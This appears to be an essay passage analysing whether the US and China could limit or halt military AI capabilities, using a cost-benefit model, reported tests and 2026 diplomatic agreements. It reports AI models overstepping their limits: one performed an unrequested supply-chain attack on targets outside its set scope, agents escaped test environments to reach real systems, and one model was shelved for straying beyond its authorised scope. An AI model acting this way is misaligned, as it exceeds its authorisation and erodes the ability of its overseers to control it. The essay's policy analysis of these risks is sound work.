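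The ratings below are based on test results and public statements, mostly from the United States and China, because a halt could hardly work without those two countries. War plans would be better evidence, but governments keep them secret.

### Cyber attacks

Both countries already employ large numbers of people to break into foreign computer networks. AI could let them do this faster and on a larger scale, because a system that finds and exploits flaws by itself does not need a skilled person at every step. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, was its first to reach "Critical", the highest cyber level in its safety framework.

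Later that month Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web, the model completed a simulated supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Such an attack reaches a target by corrupting software that the target gets from someone else. A simulation does not show that the attack would work against an alert defender, but a gain of this size between two models suggests that the next one could be very useful to an attacker.

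If both sides had such systems, each could also use them to find and repair flaws in its own networks, so their advantages might partly cancel out. But the United States and China also spy on many other countries, and the systems would help with that regardless of what the rival has, just as intermediate-range missiles are useful against other countries regardless of the rival's arsenal. The *Indian Express* opinion article "US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable" argues that both governments would presumably value AI that finds vulnerabilities, but that neither wants it to spread to malicious users or start a crisis by accident.

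If the military-value claim is right, governments can be expected to refuse to ban or cap an AI capability they prize. At most, they might agree to talk about incidents, keep the capability from others, or accept a narrow rule on targets. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes two proposals for such a rule. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, would let only humans start AI-enabled cyber attacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai would forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems autonomously. Neither rule would constrain a government much, since it could still order the attack.

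### Intelligence and targeting

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, lists the military advantages that AI may bring, including better intelligence analysis, targeting recommendations, command and control, and routine office work. American and Chinese officials say they want these advantages. In September, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that on 30 September Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

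Like a minefield, an accurate picture of the battlefield is useful to a defender even when the attacker has one too. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, told the broadcaster VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its enemies. But if both sides speed up equally, neither gains an advantage and both have less time to notice a mistake. The two governments could therefore share an interest in slowing some decisions down, although neither would give up battlefield intelligence.

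Armies would lose less from a halt here than from one in cyber operations, because existing systems can do much of this work. But they would still lose something, and an inspector could hardly tell a logistics program from a targeting one. If the claim is right, states will not limit the capability itself and will at most agree to a loose rule about which decisions people must make.

### Automated AI research

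An AI system that can do AI research has little military value of its own, but it can improve every other capability, possibly so fast that a small lead becomes permanent. Anthropic said in September that its Claude models had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so the figure is only a rough guide.

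The two governments seem to see this capability differently. President Trump has repeatedly said that whoever wins AI wins, which implies that he places a very high value on sole possession. The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* quotes Kyle Chan of Brookings, who thinks Chinese companies have too little computing power to expect a runaway feedback loop soon. He adds that Beijing worries more about AI helping to start a mass movement against the Communist Party. If he is right, the US has the most to give up and is also closest to the danger, while China sees little urgency. The claim predicts no agreement for now, and a cap at best if both governments come to fear the result more than they want it.

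### Help with biological weapons

In June Anthropic said that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" who want chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic also judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel weapons of these kinds.

The reasoning of 1969 applies to AI models that explain how to grow a pathogen. A country with nuclear weapons and its own microbiologists gains little from such a model, but a small group or a poor state might gain a lot. Powerful states should therefore be willing to ban companies from supplying this help, just as they renounced biological weapons. Compliance would be difficult to check, because a model that helps design a vaccine needs much of the same knowledge, and a government with a secret programme could keep an unrestricted model for itself. Governments may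 also be in no hurry to ban something of little value to them, as happened with the draft treaty on radiological weapons.

### Systems that their owners cannot control

A system that does not reliably do what its owner wants may have a negative sole-possession value. Suppose it works with probability 1 − q and gains its owner G, but escapes control with probability q and costs its owner D. Its expected value to a state that has it alone is:

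A = (1 − q)G − qD

The expected gain is negative when q is larger than G/(G + D). If G is 20 and D is 180, the break-even value of q is 10 per cent. An official who puts q at 5 per cent expects to gain 10 and wants the system, while a colleague who puts it at 15 per cent expects to lose 10 and does not want it.

If A is negative but L is still larger than C, the two states are in Jervis's stag hunt, and each builds the system only if it expects the other to. But an escaped system might harm both countries regardless of who built it, so a state that built a second system would add another chance of an accident that could harm it. C could then be larger than L. If so, each state would do better to abstain whatever the other did, and neither would need a treaty once it believed this.

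There is some evidence that q is above zero for current systems. The testers at the AI Security Institute had not asked Astra to carry out the supply-chain attack, and its targets lay outside the scope they had set. The Indian Express article notes that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta had all escaped their test environments in the preceding months and reached real systems without permission. It attributes the escapes to poorly designed environments, which suggests that better engineering could lower the risk. In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. As the argument above would suggest, a company thus held back a product it could not fully control, even though no treaty required it to. However, keeping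 a model off the market is much easier than giving up the research behind it.

| Capability | Value to one side alone | Value once both have it | Added to existing forces | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | High | Partly cancels, but useful against other countries | High and rising | Talks only |
| Intelligence and targeting | High | Useful to both, except for speed | Moderate | Nothing on the capability, perhaps loose rules on use |
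| Automated AI research | Possibly decisive | Unclear, and very low if control fails | Very high | Nothing for now, a cap if fear grows |
| Help with biological weapons | Low for nuclear powers | Low | Low | Narrow ban, hard to check |
| Systems beyond their owner's control | Negative, if the owner sees the danger | Negative | Negative | Ban, but only once both governments see the danger |

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

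In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement resembles the bans on weapons in Antarctica and on the seabed, because neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. It was also narrow. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that the two countries had converged on an important point, but both showed signs of building AI more deeply into their nuclear and related systems.

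Trump and Xi later discussed AI more broadly in Washington in September 2026. A White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) announced a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

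Lonergan points out that none of this is arms control, because it does not restrain either country's AI and includes no enforcement or verification. She prefers to judge the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so less likely to go to war by accident. By that standard they could succeed without restraining any capability. They might also make a later limit more likely. If the two governments told each other about systems that had escaped control, their estimates of q could converge, and a ban on such systems depends on both estimates being high. But either government may prefer to hide its accidents, since reporting them could expose a weakness.

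The third understanding came out of the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent described it to CNBC the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". The first phrase would cover a drone choosing a single truck as a target, but the second might not.

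No written text settles which of them applies. VOA reports that the understanding was missing from every written statement released after the talks. In the Chinese account carried by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, a broader statement that commits neither country to anything specific. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, which operations count as major, or how much a human would have to do.

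Even with a text, this would be a rule about how armies use a weapon, and in Scharre and Lamberth's table no rule of that kind fully held. It would also be shallow, because a commander who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is "involved". Liao warns that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. Jiang had proposed a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries could not use the same words for very different practices. American law might eventually supply part of a definition. In June Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill on human responsibility for military AI, but Congress has not passed it.

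So far the agreements match the table fairly well. Where the capability is valuable, the governments have agreed to talk and have accepted rules that require them to give up little they wanted. But this is a weak test of the predictions. Most of the agreements came before them, and the match could have other explanations, including the difficulty of inspecting software and the hostility between the two countries. Rivals also rarely make new agreements, so a forecast of "talks only" would probably have been right for almost any weapon.

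The claim leaves room for a ban on AI help with biological weapons, but the September accounts report no such ban. The closest they come is a Chinese statement that the two countries can jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. The lack of a ban does not contradict the claim, which is not that states will ban everything of low military value.

### Why both governments refuse to slow down

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that he did not want a complete halt. He proposed independent safety evaluators inside the companies, coordination among leading developers, and more international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they agreed with him.

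Both governments rejected the idea within two days. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026). On the same day, Trump called warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China (CBS News, *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*) and told the head of the chipmaker Nvidia that the whole thing was "a hoax" (Mint, *AI development pace debate grows*).

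A week later, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI" (The Korea Times, *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump*, 2026). After meeting Xi that week, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Chinese AI experts have also rejected the calls to slow down, arguing that innovation should continue alongside safety measures (Kanchwala, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, 2026).

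The pessimistic argument predicts these refusals, but the officials' reasons are more informative. Many concern L, the loss to a state that holds back alone. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing rules into law would mean losing the race to China. Bessent argued for staying ahead on the grounds that American laboratories at the frontier were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Somebody who thinks this way might still accept a limit that bound China equally, if he believed China would keep to it.

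China also worries about unequal terms. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, told CBS News that Beijing views a slowdown as an American effort to assert technological dominance. Amodei's essay gave China reason to think so. He wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible over autocracies so that they would have time to slow down safely, and he supported tighter controls on exports of AI technology to China. The state-backed newspaper Global Times called his proposal a "Cold War playbook". For China, his plan resembles the unequal naval ratio of 1922, except that China would have no part in negotiating it.

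Both governments have shown some concern about the danger. Xi warned in June of a "loss of control" over AI, and China's internet regulator stressed in a safety framework the need to monitor whether the technology is moving beyond human control. Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, wrote that the danger of human extinction was growing by the day. After Shenzhen, Trump said he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He also said he would not accept rules that destroyed trillions of dollars of value. That objection is about the civilian economy and would apply even if armies had no interest in AI.

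### A halt aimed at systems that endanger their owners

The pessimistic argument assumes that armed forces would still prize the forbidden capabilities after a rival had them too, which advocates of a halt can deny. Representative Yassamin Ansari, for instance, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, and the draft treaty of 2025 would ban superintelligence worldwide. Such advocates mainly fear a system that nobody can control, and such a system is worth little to any army. On this view, a halt is more like the ban on biological weapons than a ban on battleships.

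A halt is difficult because one system has many uses. A chemist can destroy nerve agent and keep making pesticide, but no developer knows how to train a far more capable general model that is useless for cyber attacks or targeting. In the formula above, G is the gain from all of a system's uses together. If its military and civilian uses raise G from 20 to 60 while D stays at 180, the break-even point for q rises from 10 to 25 per cent. A government could then put the chance of disaster at one in five and still expect to gain by building the system.

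In the AI Security Institute's test, the same runs showed both a skill that a military hacker would want and a failure to stay within bounds. An official could see that result as a reason to stop, or as a reason to fund the engineering that would make the skill usable.

Advocates of a halt can answer that armies would keep every capability below the threshold and give up only further improvement. That may be a modest sacrifice for intelligence analysis, but it looks larger for cyber operations, given how far Astra outperformed the earlier model. The sacrifice also grows each year that rivals outside the agreement improve their systems.

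### Uncertainty about the value and the lead

Nobody has fought a war with the systems a halt would forbid, so their military value is still a guess. Scharre and Lamberth thought in 2022 that a ban on all military uses of AI was probably infeasible but that agreements on particular uses might be possible. They advised acting before armies depend on a weapon. That is harder now that officials in both countries describe AI as central to war, but the advice may still apply to capabilities that do not yet exist.

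Uncertainty about who will lead can make a ban attractive to both sides, but American officials sound confident of their country's lead. Trump says the United States is "leading in AI by a lot". Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own advanced chips. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. A government that expects such restrictions to lengthen its lead has less reason to give up that lead in a negotiation.

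In the repeated game, a government's choice depends heavily on how long it expects its lead to last. If a government with a d of 0.9 a year and a lead that is not decisive expects to be alone with a capability for five years, it will refuse restraint when its yearly gain in that time is more than about 1.4 times its yearly loss afterwards. If it expects to be alone for only six months, the gain has to be more than about 18 times the loss. American governments overestimated how long their lead would last in atomic bombs and in missiles with multiple warheads. If Washington is making the same mistake about AI, it is refusing restraint partly because of an error that events could correct, though by then both sides might have the capability in service.

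### Caps in place of a ban

States have often capped weapons they would not renounce, so a limit on computing power, of the kind Finke proposes, has better precedents than a ban. But the ratio between the American and Chinese limits would be hard to settle. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest American training runs use 10 units of computing and the largest Chinese ones use 3. An equal cap of 12 would halt American growth almost at once and let China quadruple the size of its runs. Americans who want to stay ahead would see that as giving away their lead. A cap that kept the ratio at 10 to 3 would write China's inferiority into a treaty, and many Japanese officers turned against the naval agreements because they did the same to Japan.

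Negotiators could get around this by setting the ceiling high enough that neither side has to change its plans soon. SALT I did something similar for American land-based missiles. Governments might well sign such a cap, and it would give inspectors practice, but it would not act as a halt for several years. Sceptics could therefore still be right that the two countries will not limit increasingly capable AI in the ways that matter to advocates.

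### Belief in a decisive lead

A more serious obstacle for both bans and caps is the belief that the first country to build some AI system will win permanently. In the repeated game, if A is 20 and C is 1, even a very patient government will keep an agreement only when m, the chance that the victim of a breach ever catches up, is at least 0.95. A leader who sincerely holds this belief must put m far below 0.95.

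Nobody has shown that AI would give anyone such a lead. The atomic monopoly looked more decisive than any software does today, and it lasted four years. But the belief that AI would give such a lead can prevent an agreement even if it is false, and politicians have reasons to repeat it because it justifies both spending and light regulation.

Fear of losing control works in the other direction. If both governments thought that mutual possession would leave each of them 20 worse off as well, the required m would fall from 0.95 to 0.5. A halt would still require a better than even chance of catching up, unless monitoring could expose a breach before it brought any head start. If a government believes it would also lose control of its own system, A falls, and so does the temptation to cheat. The prospects for a halt therefore depend less on how useful AI becomes than on whether leaders in both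 countries think they could control it.

Liao expects fatal AI mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". An accident could raise both governments' estimates of q at the same time, which years of dialogue might not do. But a government that watched a rival's AI system cause a disaster might instead blame the rival's engineers and decide that it needed a better system. After Germany released chlorine at Ypres, Britain and France saw what gas did to their troops and responded by making their own.
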